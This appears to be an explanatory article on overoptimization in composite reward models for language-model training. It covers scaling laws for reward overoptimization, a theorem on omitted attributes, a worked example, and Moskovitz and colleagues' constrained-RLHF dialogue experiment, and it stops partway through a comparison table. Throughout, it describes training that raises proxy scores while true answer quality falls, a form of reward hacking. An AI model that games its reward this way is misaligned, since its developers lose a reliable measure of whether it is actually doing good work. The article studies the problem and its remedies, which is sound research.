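# Overoptimization of Individual Components in Composite Reward Models

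## Composite rewards and the point where a score stops tracking quality

A composite reward is a training reward computed from two or more separate scores, usually by a weighted sum. Developers of language models use composite rewards because no single score captures everything they want from an answer. A chat assistant might be scored on helpfulness, correctness, brevity and whether it follows a requested format. True quality is what the developers want, as judged by people or by a substitute measure not used in training. Each score, or component, tracks true quality only up to a point. Beyond that point, training can keep raising the score while the answers get worse, which is called overoptimization. In a composite reward, this tends to happen first to the component that training can raise most easily.

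### How models learn from a reward

Most research on overoptimization grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique behind the first ChatGPT. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human judgments about which of two answers is better and use them to train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a score. Finally, the language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. In a newer variant, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the score comes from a program, such as a maths checker or a set of software tests.

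The usual way to fit a reward model is with the Bradley–Terry formula. If two answers score r₁ and r₂, the formula gives the probability that a person prefers the first as 1 / (1 + exp(r₂ − r₁)). Equal scores mean a 50 percent chance, and a one-point lead means a 73 percent chance. Only the difference between scores matters, so the score has no natural zero. It also doesn't share a unit with other measures, such as word count, so the two are awkward to add.

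Reinforcement learning will push a model toward any text that the reward model overrates, however odd. Developers therefore usually subtract from the reward a penalty for straying from the starting model. For each answer, the penalty is proportional to log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)], where π(y|x) is the probability of answer y to prompt x under the model in training and π₀(y|x) is its probability under the starting model. Averaged over the trained model's own answers, this logarithm is the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's output distribution has moved and is zero when the two models behave identically.

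Two learning algorithms recur in this literature. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman and colleagues introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), makes choices more likely if they earned more reward than expected and less likely if they earned less. A helper network estimates the expected reward. PPO also clips each update, so that there is no further gain from moving the ratio of new to old probability beyond a narrow band around 1. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), doesn't use a helper network. Instead, the model writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation (*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs*, 2026). If all the answers in a group score the same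 on one component of a composite reward, that component therefore has no effect on the comparison, and the update depends only on the others.

### Why developers add scores together

Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, give two practical reasons for using composite rewards: several scores measure a model's behaviour in more detail than a single score does, and developers can retrain or replace one component without changing the others.

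*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey from Fudan University (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), describes any single score as a lossy compression. Truthfulness, tone, safety and much else are combined into one number, so answers of very different quality can get the same score. The features that survive tend to be easy to measure, such as length, formatting or a deferential manner. They are also easier to produce than better reasoning, so training shifts toward them. Splitting the reward into parts looks like a natural remedy, since a separate score for brevity can offset a helpfulness score that makes answers longer.

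But summing the components produces a single number again, and a rise in that number doesn't show which component rose. Components can also conflict. Refusing a request, for example, may raise the safety score but lower the helpfulness score. Moskovitz and colleagues point out that early stopping, the simplest cure for overoptimization of one score, works poorly for several because different components stop tracking quality at different values. Stopping in time for one component may be far too soon for another.

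### The rise and fall of true quality

The classic measurements concern a single reward model. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, wanted full curves of true quality against the amount of optimization, but collecting enough human ratings would have been too expensive. They instead took a reward model with 6 billion parameters and defined its score as true quality. A stronger reward model that stands in for human judgment in an experiment is called a gold reward model. Theirs labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They held back a tenth of these for testing and used the rest to train smaller proxy models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. Then they optimized against the proxies and recorded both the proxy and gold scores.

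They did this with PPO and with best-of-n sampling, which leaves the language model unchanged. The model writes n answers, and the one with the highest proxy score is kept as the output. Best-of-n still shifts the distribution of outputs, by a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 5.9 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms) for n = 1,000.

Under both methods the proxy score climbed while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. Two short formulas fit the gold curves well:

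best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the gold score, set to zero for the starting model, and d is the square root of the KL divergence. The coefficient α stands for the gain per unit of distance and β for the rate at which the gain erodes. Both are fitted constants, with separate values for each method, and they vary with the size of the proxy and the amount of data behind it. A little algebra shows what the formulas imply. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back at zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks where log d = α/β − 1 and returns to zero at about 2.7 times the distance of its peak. Any further and the model is worse than before training began. (The second formula has infinite slope at d = 0, so Gao and colleagues don't trust it very near the start.)

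Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it still held when they extended the experiment to n = 60,000. This was a fair test, because it is easy to overfit a formula to the data used to choose it.

Larger proxies had smaller β, meaning their scores stayed useful for longer. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimization because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Gao and colleagues attribute the downturn mostly to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data, and give answer length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model would learn that longer is better, and optimization would then make answers longer than any in that data.

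Overoptimization differs from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones, by the same measure. Lambert stresses that an overoptimized model does improve on the measure, for both old and new prompts, but that the measure was never quite the right one.

In these experiments, the popular KL penalty made training settle earlier but did not change the gold score at any given KL divergence, so stopping early would have worked as well. Gao and colleagues were less sure of this result than of the others because it seemed sensitive to training settings. A larger limitation is that the gold model is correct by definition, so the experiments leave out any gap between what labellers mark as better and what people want. In a forum summary, the paper's first author, leogao, wrote that this missing gap plausibly contains most of the difficulty.

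Some evidence from real human preferences supports this. Lambert reproduces a 2022 experiment in which Bai and colleagues at Anthropic split a set of preference data in half, trained a reward model on each half, and optimized against the first. After about 150,000 training samples, gains on the first model stopped carrying over to the second. The test may understate overoptimization, because two models trained on the same kind of labels are likely to share some errors.

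### What later experiments changed

Later studies have found the same rise and fall in quality. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reports that true quality improves at first and then often declines. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found the pattern even without a separate reward model to exploit. They studied direct preference optimization and two related methods, which train the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. On a summarization task judged by GPT-4, quality rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. Under loose KL limits, the best model often appeared after a quarter of the first pass through the data.

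Later evidence supports the shape of the curve more than the exact formula. Rafailov and colleagues report that Gao's reinforcement learning formula fits their win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, the square root of the KL divergence, fits about as well as Gao's formula. That quadratic is essentially the best-of-n formula, so the logarithm in the reinforcement learning formula may be specific to one setup.

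Gao and colleagues also predicted that if developers collect fresh labels and train a new reward model in each of k rounds, the final gold score would rise by βd log k, at least until k gets too large for the formula to apply. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four such rounds on small models in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. Overoptimization shrank from round to round, but the gains levelled off after about three rounds, and a little overoptimization remained after the fourth under every variant they tried.

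The original study could not pin down the role of data. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose a law in which the best achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the permitted KL divergence. The intuition comes from picking the best of N random draws from a bell curve, where the expected gain grows as √(2 log N). A set of M comparisons carries information about at most 2M answers, which limits how much selection it can support. Once K exceeds roughly log M, there is no data to support further movement. Taken at face value, the law implies that collecting more labels helps little, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the attainable gain by only about 40 percent.

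Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and obtained very close fits. However, plain log M fits nearly as well for their smallest proxy. Their tests also used best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled answers, not reinforcement learning.

Gao and colleagues had guessed that two reward models with equal error on held-out comparisons would be equally robust to optimization, and found weak evidence for it. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, give reason to doubt that test accuracy alone determines robustness. They trained language models to judge creative writing, some of which reasoned before giving a verdict and some of which answered immediately. The reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often at every size, yet in seven of eight matched settings, training with the direct judges produced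 better writers. In one run with a reasoning judge, the writer's gold Elo rating, which is based on head-to-head comparisons, peaked at 803 and then fell to 501, below the 542 that a writer trained with an off-the-shelf judge reached at the same step.

The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so the reasoning itself may not be the cause. Even so, a component's accuracy on a fixed test set is probably a poor guide to how far a developer can trust it.

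### What happens to whatever the reward omits

These experiments show that scores stop tracking quality but don't fully explain why. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) offers a theoretical argument. In its model, the world has L attributes, and a person's utility rises with each of them. Each attribute has a minimum value, and resources are limited, so past some point more of one attribute means less of another. A machine maximizes, within those resource limits, a proxy objective that rises with only J of the attributes, where J is less than L.

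Their first theorem is that if this process converges, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, lowering it slightly would free resources to raise an attribute in the proxy. That would increase the proxy, so the process could not have converged.

That need not be a disaster, since the floor might be tolerable. The second theorem gives two conditions under which it is disastrous. First, for every level of utility, the set of states that are both feasible and at least that good must be closed and bounded. Loosely, going far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad. Second, the floor of an omitted attribute must be low enough. Optimizing the proxy then drives utility below any given level. Under some technical assumptions, the first condition holds if the utility gained per unit of resource used on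 an attribute shrinks toward zero as the attribute grows, which is a form of diminishing returns.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. Utility is the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, and the squares of the four may add up to at most 100. The best balance sets each at 5, for a total of 20. Optimizing a proxy that counts only revenue and engagement quality sets those two at about 7.1 and the others at zero, for a total of about 14. The omitted attributes fall only to zero in this example, but the theorem concerns cases where they can fall much further.

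The theorem matters for composite rewards because it holds for any J smaller than L. Adding a component brings one more attribute into the reward, but the conclusion still applies to the attributes left out. The theorem describes where unlimited optimization ends up, but it doesn't show when the decline begins, and real training runs stop. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the problem disappears if the machine holds the omitted attributes fixed, and that a person who revises the proxy often enough can keep utility rising, provided the machine wastes no resources and changes the world slowly. A KL penalty roughly resembles the first remedy, but it keeps everything, good and bad, near where it started.

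### A worked example and the proxy point

A reward can mention every relevant component and still go wrong, if it treats more as always better. Suppose that an answer's quality depends on its amount of detail, a, and its amount of supporting evidence, b:

quality = (2a − a²) + (2b − b²)

Each part rises until its component reaches 1, then falls as further detail becomes padding and further evidence becomes clutter. The training reward is a + b. Each unit of detail (a) uses 1 unit of a fixed budget, each unit of evidence (b) uses 4, and the total budget is 4. The budget stands for whatever limits a training run, such as its length or the permitted KL divergence.

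Each unit of budget adds one point of reward if it goes to a and a quarter of a point if it goes to b, so maximizing the reward puts everything into a. As a goes from 0 to 4, the reward rises steadily from 0 to 4, while quality goes from 0 to 1, then falls to 0, −3 and −8. Quality rose and then fell in the experiments too.

Reducing the weight on a doesn't solve the problem, because no fixed weight selects a good mixture of a and b. With a reward of wa + b, each unit of budget adds w to the reward if spent on a and 0.25 if spent on b. If w is above 0.25, the whole budget still goes to a and quality is −8. If w is below 0.25, the whole budget goes to b and quality is 1. At exactly 0.25, every way of spending the full budget earns the same reward, so the reward doesn't favor any mixture.

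A cap works much better. If raising a above 1 adds no reward, one unit of the budget goes to a, the remaining three raise b to 0.75, and quality is about 1.94, only slightly below the best attainable.

| Training rule | a | b | a + b | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximize a + b | 4 | 0 | 4 | −8 |
| Weight on a below 0.25 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cap a at 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.75 | 1.938 |
| Best attainable | 0.94 | 0.76 | 1.71 | 1.941 |

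The abrupt flip at 0.25 comes from the linear costs. If each further unit of a component cost more than the last, some weight would produce a sensible mixture. But the right weight would generally change with the budget, and with a large enough budget, every pair of positive weights would push at least one component too far. Moskovitz and colleagues similarly point out that in real training, the best weighting holds only for a set training duration.

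Moskovitz and colleagues use "proxy point" for the value beyond which raising a component further lowers true quality. In the example, the proxy point is 1 for both a and b. Reaching both would take 5, but the budget is 4, so the best achievable answer stops short of each, and much further short on the component that uses more of the budget. The best value for a component raised alone may not be its best value when the components are raised together. This can happen because the budget is tight, or because real scores overlap, so that raising one changes how much of the other is still useful. In a dialogue experiment with two rewards, Moskovitz and colleagues found that the joint optimum differed from the two proxy points they had measured separately.

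## Two dialogue rewards with separate turning points

Moskovitz and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, their dialogue experiment is the first study of overoptimization in composite rewards. They measured the values at which two scores stopped tracking quality, first separately and then jointly, and later trained models to stop at those values. How well that training works depends on how accurately they measured them.

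### The task and its two rewards

The task is to write the next utterance in an everyday conversation, given a snippet of up to five utterances. The conversations come from *DailyDialog* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2017), a set of 13,118 dialogues collected from websites where learners of English practise speaking. A typical dialogue has about eight turns of about 15 tokens each. Moskovitz and colleagues used GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, with 35,000 utterances for training and 3,000 each for validation and testing.

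They took this setup from Sifa, Bauckhage and colleagues (2022), in *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing*, who had trained dialogue models on a weighted sum of the same two scores:

reward = α₁ × METEOR + α₂ × intent

Both scores compare the model's reply with the reference, which is the line that actually comes next in the dialogue.

METEOR comes from machine translation and measures shared wording. It pairs up words in the reply and the reference that are identical, have the same stem or are synonyms. If P is the share of the reply's words that find a match and R is the share of the reference's words that do, the standard form of the score is

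METEOR = [10PR / (R + 9P)] × [1 − 0.5(c/m)³]

where m is the number of matched words and c is the number of unbroken stretches they form. The first bracket is an average that favors R heavily, so leaving out the reference's words costs more than adding extra ones. The second is a penalty for scrambled or interrupted phrasing.

Suppose the reference is "I am really sorry to hear that" and the model writes "I am sorry to hear it". Five words match, so P is 5/6, R is 5/7 and the first bracket is about 0.72. The matches form two stretches, "I am" and "sorry to hear", which lowers the score by 3 percent to 0.70. "How awful! What will you do now?" might be just as good a reply, but it scores zero.

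The intent score is 1 if a reply has the same intent as the reference and 0 otherwise, regardless of wording or subject, so the average is the share of replies that match. Li and colleagues had three annotators label every utterance as giving information, asking a question, directing (a request or suggestion, for example) or committing (such as accepting a request). Moskovitz and colleagues used a fine-tuned version of the language model RoBERTa to classify the model's replies in the same way. If the reference is "How much is it?", then "Where is the station?" scores 1 because both are questions.

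Giving information, one of the four intents, accounts for 45.2 percent of the utterances in the dataset, so a model that only gave information would score about 0.45.

### A stand-in for quality

Finding where a score stops tracking quality requires measuring quality repeatedly during training. Human ratings would have been expensive, so Moskovitz and colleagues averaged six automatic metrics, none of which was used as a reward. The metrics came from allenai's *RL4LMs*, a code library for training language models by reinforcement learning.

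| Metric | Group | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | Lexical | Share of the reply's word sequences that also occur in the reference, with a penalty for short replies |
| SacreBLEU | Lexical | BLEU in a standardized implementation |
| ROUGE-2 | Lexical | Two-word sequences common to reply and reference |
| Unique-3 | Diversity | Three-word sequences that occur only once in all the output |
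| Vocabulary size-3 | Diversity | Number of different three-word sequences in the output |
| Maximum length | Diversity | Number of words in the longest reply |

These metrics have very different units, so Moskovitz and colleagues rescaled each to run from 0 to 1 over the range of values in their single-reward training runs. They then averaged within each group and took the mean of the two groups:

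evaluation score = ½ × [(x_s + x_r + x_b)/3 + (x_u + x_v + x_m)/3]

Here x_s, x_r and x_b are the rescaled SacreBLEU, ROUGE-2 and BLEU, and x_u, x_v and x_m are the rescaled diversity metrics in the order of the table. A model with a lexical average of 0.6 and a diversity average of 0.7 scores 0.65, as does one with averages of 0.3 and 1.0.

Because of the rescaling, a score of 1 would mean only that a run had the best result on every metric among these runs, which could still be poor. Rescaling can also magnify small differences. In later runs on the same task, ROUGE-2 stayed between roughly 0.010 and 0.014, so replies shared almost no two-word sequences with the references at any stage. If the single-reward runs covered a similar range, a change of about 0.004 could move the rescaled metric from one end of its scale to the other.

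The diversity half also depends on length. One of its metrics is the length of the longest reply. The other two count three-word sequences across the whole output, and for a fixed number of prompts, longer replies generally contain more of them.

### A separate peak for each reward

Moskovitz and colleagues trained GPT-2 with PPO on METEOR alone and, in separate runs, on intent alone, using five random seeds for each reward. They left out the KL penalty because they wanted to overoptimize each reward. By default they queried the evaluation score 20 times per run, recording both rewards each time.

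They then plotted the evaluation score against the training reward, averaged over the seeds, and took the reward value at the peak as the proxy point. Because they plotted against reward instead of training time, the proxy point is a reward threshold that a developer can also use in a run that learns faster or slower than the original.

The evaluation score rose and then fell as each reward increased. In the intent plot, match rates range from roughly 0.44 to 0.50 and evaluation scores from about 0.45 to 0.65. In the METEOR plot, METEOR scores range from roughly 0.18 to 0.23 and evaluation scores from about 0.56 to 0.66. The evaluation score also rose and then fell as the KL divergence increased to about 1.75. Moskovitz and colleagues mark the peaks with dashed lines but don't print their values.

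The intent score rises and falls within a range of about six percentage points, close to the 45 percent that a model could get by always making statements. Li and colleagues had tested systems that reply by retrieving an existing line from the dataset, and these matched the reference's intent 46 to 47 percent of the time. They warned that a higher match rate does not necessarily mean a better reply. A score that starts near its base rate and measures so little of the content would probably not be useful for long.

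### One surface for both rewards

Both rewards change during composite training, and Moskovitz and colleagues suspected that any correlation between them would shift the proxy points. They therefore treated the evaluation score as a function of both METEOR and intent, and looked for its maximum.

They pooled the measurements from all ten runs and used least squares to fit a degree-10 polynomial that gives the evaluation score as a function of intent and METEOR.

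High-degree polynomials tend to swing wildly where there is no data, so the highest point of the raw fit could easily be one of those swings. To avoid mistaking a swing for the true maximum, Moskovitz and colleagues estimated how densely the data covered each part of the plane. They used kernel density estimation, which places a small bell-shaped bump on every data point and adds the bumps up, and hid the surface wherever the total fell below 50 per square unit. They call this masking purely heuristic and expect that others could improve on it considerably.

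Finally, they took the highest visible point on a fine grid, and a standard optimization routine gave nearly the same answer. This maximum differed from both separate peaks. They then used thresholds of 0.23 for METEOR and 0.48 for intent.

No run had reached that maximum, because each run optimized only one of the two rewards. The measurements therefore cover only paths across the plane, and the joint proxy point is a prediction about a combination of scores that no model had. Moskovitz and colleagues acknowledge this and tested the prediction by training models to the two thresholds.

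The prediction also assumes that the two rewards are enough to determine quality. Two models with the same METEOR and intent scores might differ in other ways, such as how far they have moved from the starting model, but the surface would assign them the same quality. This matters here because the runs used to build the surface had no KL penalty, while a model trained to the thresholds might stay much closer to the starting model.

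Moskovitz and colleagues print three replies to one prompt, each from a different training method. All three have a METEOR score of 0.22 and a matching intent, but their evaluation scores are 0.64, 0.66 and 0.69. These replies may illustrate the problem, but I would not rely on the numbers.

Two of the diversity metrics count word sequences across a set of replies, and the paper doesn't explain how they apply to a single reply.

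### How many evaluations the surface needs

Measuring true quality takes resources, especially when people do it, so Moskovitz and colleagues refitted the surface using 10 and then 5 evaluations from each of the same runs, instead of 20. The surface kept its basic shape, and its highest point stayed in the region where both rewards are high.

This is encouraging but weaker than it looks. A degree-10 polynomial in two variables has 66 coefficients. Ten runs supply 200 measurements if each has 20 evaluations, but only 50 if each has 5. Fifty measurements cannot determine 66 coefficients, so many surfaces would fit the data equally well, and the one reported would depend on the fitting software. Even 200 measurements carry less information than 200 independent ones, because successive points in a training run lie close together. Moskovitz and colleagues report no fit with a simpler polynomial,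 such as a quadratic with 6 coefficients, and no margin of error for the maximum.

The check also reuses the same ten runs, so it shows how the surface responds to fewer evaluations per run, but not how far the maximum would move with ten new runs. A location "where both rewards are high" is also much less precise than a pair of thresholds with two decimal places.

With human raters, even the smallest version would be a large project. In their study of this task, Sifa and colleagues collected 300 ratings per system by having three people rate each of 100 replies. At that rate, 50 evaluations would take 15,000 ratings and 200 would take 60,000. Average quality across their six systems ranged only from 3.20 to 3.59 on a five-point scale, and the raters agreed only weakly. Finding the peak of a single training curve would require detecting differences smaller than this range. Moskovitz and colleagues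 suggest that well-funded developers could occasionally pause training to consult people, or use feedback from another AI model.

### A metric chosen to turn down

The most important limitation is how Moskovitz and colleagues chose the evaluation score. They wanted Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target, to hold for both rewards. They therefore looked for a metric that would rise and then fall as training raised METEOR or intent, and they state that they were not trying to model human preferences.

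The experiment is a test bed, built so that overoptimization occurs and a remedy can be tested. That is a legitimate way to study a remedy, but the two peaks don't show that optimizing METEOR and intent past those points makes the text worse to human readers, or that overoptimization is common in composite rewards. The score used here is also a formula, whereas the gold model that Gao and colleagues used had at least learned from human preferences.

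Moskovitz and colleagues say they studied one task in depth because they had limited computing resources, with each run taking 8 to 10 hours on a single GPU. They used GPT-2 because earlier work had. They considered overlap with the reference a reasonable measure of relevance for a model like GPT-2 on fairly structured dialogue, and they supplemented it with diversity metrics. They recommend more sophisticated evaluation for larger models and harder tasks.

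Word overlap is a questionable measure of a good reply, though. Li and colleagues call overlap metrics such as BLEU inadequate for dialogue, where many different replies can be equally suitable. Overlap is also close to what METEOR, one of the rewards, already measures. Sifa and colleagues group METEOR with BLEU, SacreBLEU and ROUGE, and all four compare the reply with the same reference. Half of the evaluation score is therefore similar to METEOR, which probably makes METEOR look useful for longer than it would under an independent measure.

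The same relationship could affect the intent peak. The plot of the joint surface extends to METEOR values of about 0.08, far below anything in the METEOR-only plot. If the axis range reflects the data, those low values came from the intent runs, so training on intent alone reduced overlap with the reference. Part of the fall in the evaluation score would then be a fall in that overlap. Separate curves for the lexical and diversity halves of the score would show whether this happened, but Moskovitz and colleagues plot only the combined score for these runs.

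On the same task, Sifa and colleagues found that reinforcement learning generally beat supervised training on intent accuracy and other automatic scores, but human ratings were mixed. People rated the PPO model's replies lower than the supervised model's on quality (3.32 against 3.59) but higher on coherence (4.18 against 3.96). The choice of metric therefore matters, because automatic scores and human judgments can rank the models differently. These ratings don't locate a turning point, since the reinforcement learning models trained on both rewards with a KL penalty.

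The thresholds are also specific to this setup. The largest version of GPT-2 has 1.5 billion parameters, and a stronger model would begin with different METEOR and intent scores. A developer could reuse the procedure but would have to measure new thresholds.

### Whether correlation explains the difference

Moskovitz and colleagues conclude that correlation between components has a significant effect on where the proxy points lie. This is plausible, and the earlier example with detail (a) and evidence (b) shows how it could happen. In that example, quality was (2a − a²) + (2b − b²), and the best value of each component was 1. If both are measured from the starting model's level, and training on detail also raises evidence by half as much (b = 0.5a), quality peaks at a = 1.2, because the extra evidence still helps after the extra detail has begun to hurt. If training on detail instead lowers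 evidence by half as much, quality peaks at a = 0.4. The joint optimum is still 1 for each component in both cases, so correlation distorts the result of measuring the components separately.

However, separate and joint peaks can also differ even when the two rewards are uncorrelated. Suppose that detail and evidence partly do the same job, so more of one makes the other less valuable. Subtracting ab from the quality formula represents this. If training on detail leaves evidence at 0, quality still peaks at a = 1, and if training on evidence leaves detail at 0, it peaks at b = 1. But the joint optimum is now about 0.67 for each, so a developer who trained each reward to its separate peak would push both too far.

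If correlation alone is responsible for the separate peaks, a developer might correct them by tracking how training on one component changes the other. If the components instead overlap in what they contribute to quality, the developer needs measurements at combinations of the two, which single-reward runs don't provide well.

The dialogue data are not enough to decide between the explanations. Moskovitz and colleagues report no correlation coefficient between METEOR and intent, and they measured the joint surface for only one pair of rewards, so the strength of the correlation never varied. Some of the gap between the separate and joint peaks could also come from noise or the polynomial fit. A clearer test would be to repeat the procedure with several pairs of rewards, some closely related and some nearly independent, and check whether the gap grows with the correlation.

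## Training that holds each component at its threshold

A weighted sum rewards further gains in a component at any level, so it can't hold the component at a chosen value. Moskovitz and colleagues instead set constraints at the thresholds they had estimated from the joint surface, 0.48 for intent and 0.23 for METEOR. During training, the weight on each component changes according to how far its score is from its threshold.

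### Constrained Markov decision processes

Reinforcement learning usually treats a problem as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward. For a language model, the state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the new state is that text plus the token. The policy, π, gives the probability of each token in each state. Its value, v, is the average total reward it collects, with later rewards usually counting slightly less.

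A constrained Markov decision process adds N more rewards, each with a threshold θᵢ. Let v₀ be the value under the main reward, or task reward, and vᵢ the value under the i-th added reward. The problem is then:

maximize v₀ subject to vᵢ ≥ θᵢ for i = 1, …, N

These constraints are floors. Replacing ≥ with ≤ gives ceilings, and replacing it with = gives equality constraints.

The thresholds apply to averages, so a model could meet a METEOR threshold of 0.23 by writing replies that all score 0.23, or by alternating between replies that score 0.46 and 0. Models that meet it in these two ways might differ greatly in quality.

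### The Lagrangian and its multipliers

The standard method combines the task reward and the constraints in one expression, the Lagrangian:

L(π, μ) = v₀ + Σᵢ μᵢ(vᵢ − θᵢ), with every μᵢ ≥ 0

Each μᵢ is a Lagrange multiplier. Training changes the policy to increase L and changes the multipliers to decrease it. When a component is below its floor, vᵢ − θᵢ is negative, so increasing μᵢ decreases L. Training therefore increases μᵢ, which gives the component more weight in the next policy update. When the component is above its floor, μᵢ falls toward zero.

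The solution is a saddle point, where no change to the policy alone can increase L and no change to the multipliers alone can decrease it. At that point, each component is either at its floor or above it with a multiplier of zero.

If the multipliers stay fixed, the terms μᵢθᵢ are constants, and improving the policy is ordinary reinforcement learning on v₀ + Σᵢ μᵢvᵢ. The Lagrangian method therefore trains the policy on a composite reward whose weights keep changing.

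*Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) shows these dynamics in a language model with a limit on a harmfulness cost. The multiplier rose while the cost exceeded the limit and fell once the cost dropped below it. Raising the limit made the answers more helpful but also more harmful.

Ordinary PPO training often already includes one such multiplier, the coefficient on the KL penalty. Developers commonly raise this coefficient when the KL divergence exceeds a target and lower it when the divergence falls below it. Moskovitz and colleagues point out that the coefficient changes as a Lagrange multiplier would. Their PPO baseline adjusts the coefficient this way, with a target of 0.5, so it constrains the KL divergence but neither of the two dialogue rewards.

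### One round of training

In Moskovitz and colleagues' main experiments, a full training run has 128,000 steps, split into 100 rounds of 1,280. In each round, the model first writes replies to a random sample of dialogue snippets. For every token, the algorithm then estimates an advantage, meaning how much better the outcome was than expected. It estimates separate advantages for the task reward, METEOR and intent, using a different value estimate for each.

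The algorithm then uses the current multipliers to combine the three advantages into one, and applies the usual clipped PPO update. It also updates the value estimates. It makes five passes over the round's data in small batches and adjusts the multipliers at every batch.

Noise can make raw multipliers swing wildly, so Moskovitz and colleagues pass each one through a squashing function f that limits its size. For floors and ceilings, f is the sigmoid, which gives a weight between 0 and 1. For equality constraints, it is the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), which gives a weight between −1 and 1. With step size η, the multiplier update is

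μᵢ ← μᵢ + η(θᵢ − vᵢ) f′(μᵢ)

If intent is at 0.44 and its threshold is 0.48, the shortfall is 0.04 and the multiplier rises in proportion.

The derivative f′ also makes a multiplier slow to leave an extreme value. For tanh, it equals 1 minus the square of the weight, so it falls from 1 at a weight of 0 to 0.19 at a weight of 0.9. Moskovitz and colleagues found that multipliers could stay high for too long after a component had met its constraint, so they reduced the optimizer's momentum. Because the learned value estimates were inaccurate early in training, they also switched to measuring constraint violations with the rewards actually collected over the rest of each reply.

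The formula for the mixed advantage is

A = (N − Σᵢ f(μᵢ)) A₀ + Σᵢ f(μᵢ) Aᵢ

where A₀ is the advantage for the task reward and Aᵢ the advantage for component i. The weights always add up to N, so whatever the components don't use goes to the task reward.

Suppose that the task reward is the negative KL divergence, which favors staying close to the starting model, and that the squashed multipliers are 0.6 for intent and −0.2 for METEOR. Intent has been below its threshold and METEOR above. The KL reward then gets a weight of 2 − 0.6 + 0.2 = 1.6. If a token's advantages are −0.1 for KL, 0.5 for intent and 0.3 for METEOR, the mixed advantage is

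1.6 × (−0.1) + 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.08

This result is positive, so the update makes the token more likely. If the METEOR advantage were 0.8, the result would be −0.02, and the update would make the token less likely because the token raises METEOR too much.

### How training pushes a component back down

Training directly lowers a component only if the component's weight in the mixed advantage is negative. A floor can't produce a negative weight, since its multiplier never goes below zero. Once the component has passed the floor, the algorithm can at most stop rewarding it. The component may still rise if it is correlated with another component that training is raising. The KL reward may pull it back toward its starting level, but only indirectly.

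With the sigmoid, a floor's weight shrinks gradually but doesn't reach zero, so a component above its floor still receives a small reward for rising.

*Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) includes a Lagrangian method with the same limitation. The method starts every multiplier at zero, raises it by an amount proportional to its component's shortfall, and resets it to zero whenever it would go negative. Because no multiplier can go negative, the method can restore a neglected component but can't reverse overoptimization.

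Equality constraints allow a multiplier of either sign. When the component is above its threshold, the multiplier falls below zero and penalizes the component, as in the METEOR example. A ceiling can also push a component down, because the constraint has the opposite sign in the Lagrangian, so a positive multiplier acts as a penalty. But a ceiling never pushes a component up, so it needs a task reward that does.

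### Mixing advantages under GRPO

Many developers now use GRPO, which standardizes rewards within each group of answers. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) shows that the Lagrangian method then depends on whether the algorithm adds the weighted rewards and then standardizes the sum, or standardizes each component and then adds them.

If training adds the components before normalizing, each component's effective weight is its multiplier times its standard deviation, divided by the standard deviation of the sum. Suppose the main reward is 1 for half of the answers and 0 for the rest, and 1 percent of answers violate a constraint. In a large group, the standard deviations are 0.5 and about 0.1, so with equal multipliers the main reward has five times the effective weight of the constraint. If training responds by raising the constraint's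 multiplier to 0.8 and lowering the main reward's to 0.2, the main reward still has the larger effective weight, because 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 and 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08.

Standardizing each component first gives the constraint four times the influence of the main reward, which is the ratio set by the multipliers. Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that this no longer follows the original Lagrangian exactly. But the multipliers were more stable in their gridworld test, where an agent had to reach a goal while avoiding lava and keeping its battery charged. The researchers also report better adherence to constraints in simulated driving and mathematical reasoning, with equal or better task performance.

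### Four ways to use the thresholds

Moskovitz and colleagues compared four training objectives that use the thresholds. The Greek letters in two of their names stand for the multipliers.

| Method | Objective | Role of the thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| PPO-SAT | Minimize the weighted squared distance from the thresholds | Targets |
| μ-PPO | Minimize KL divergence | Floors |
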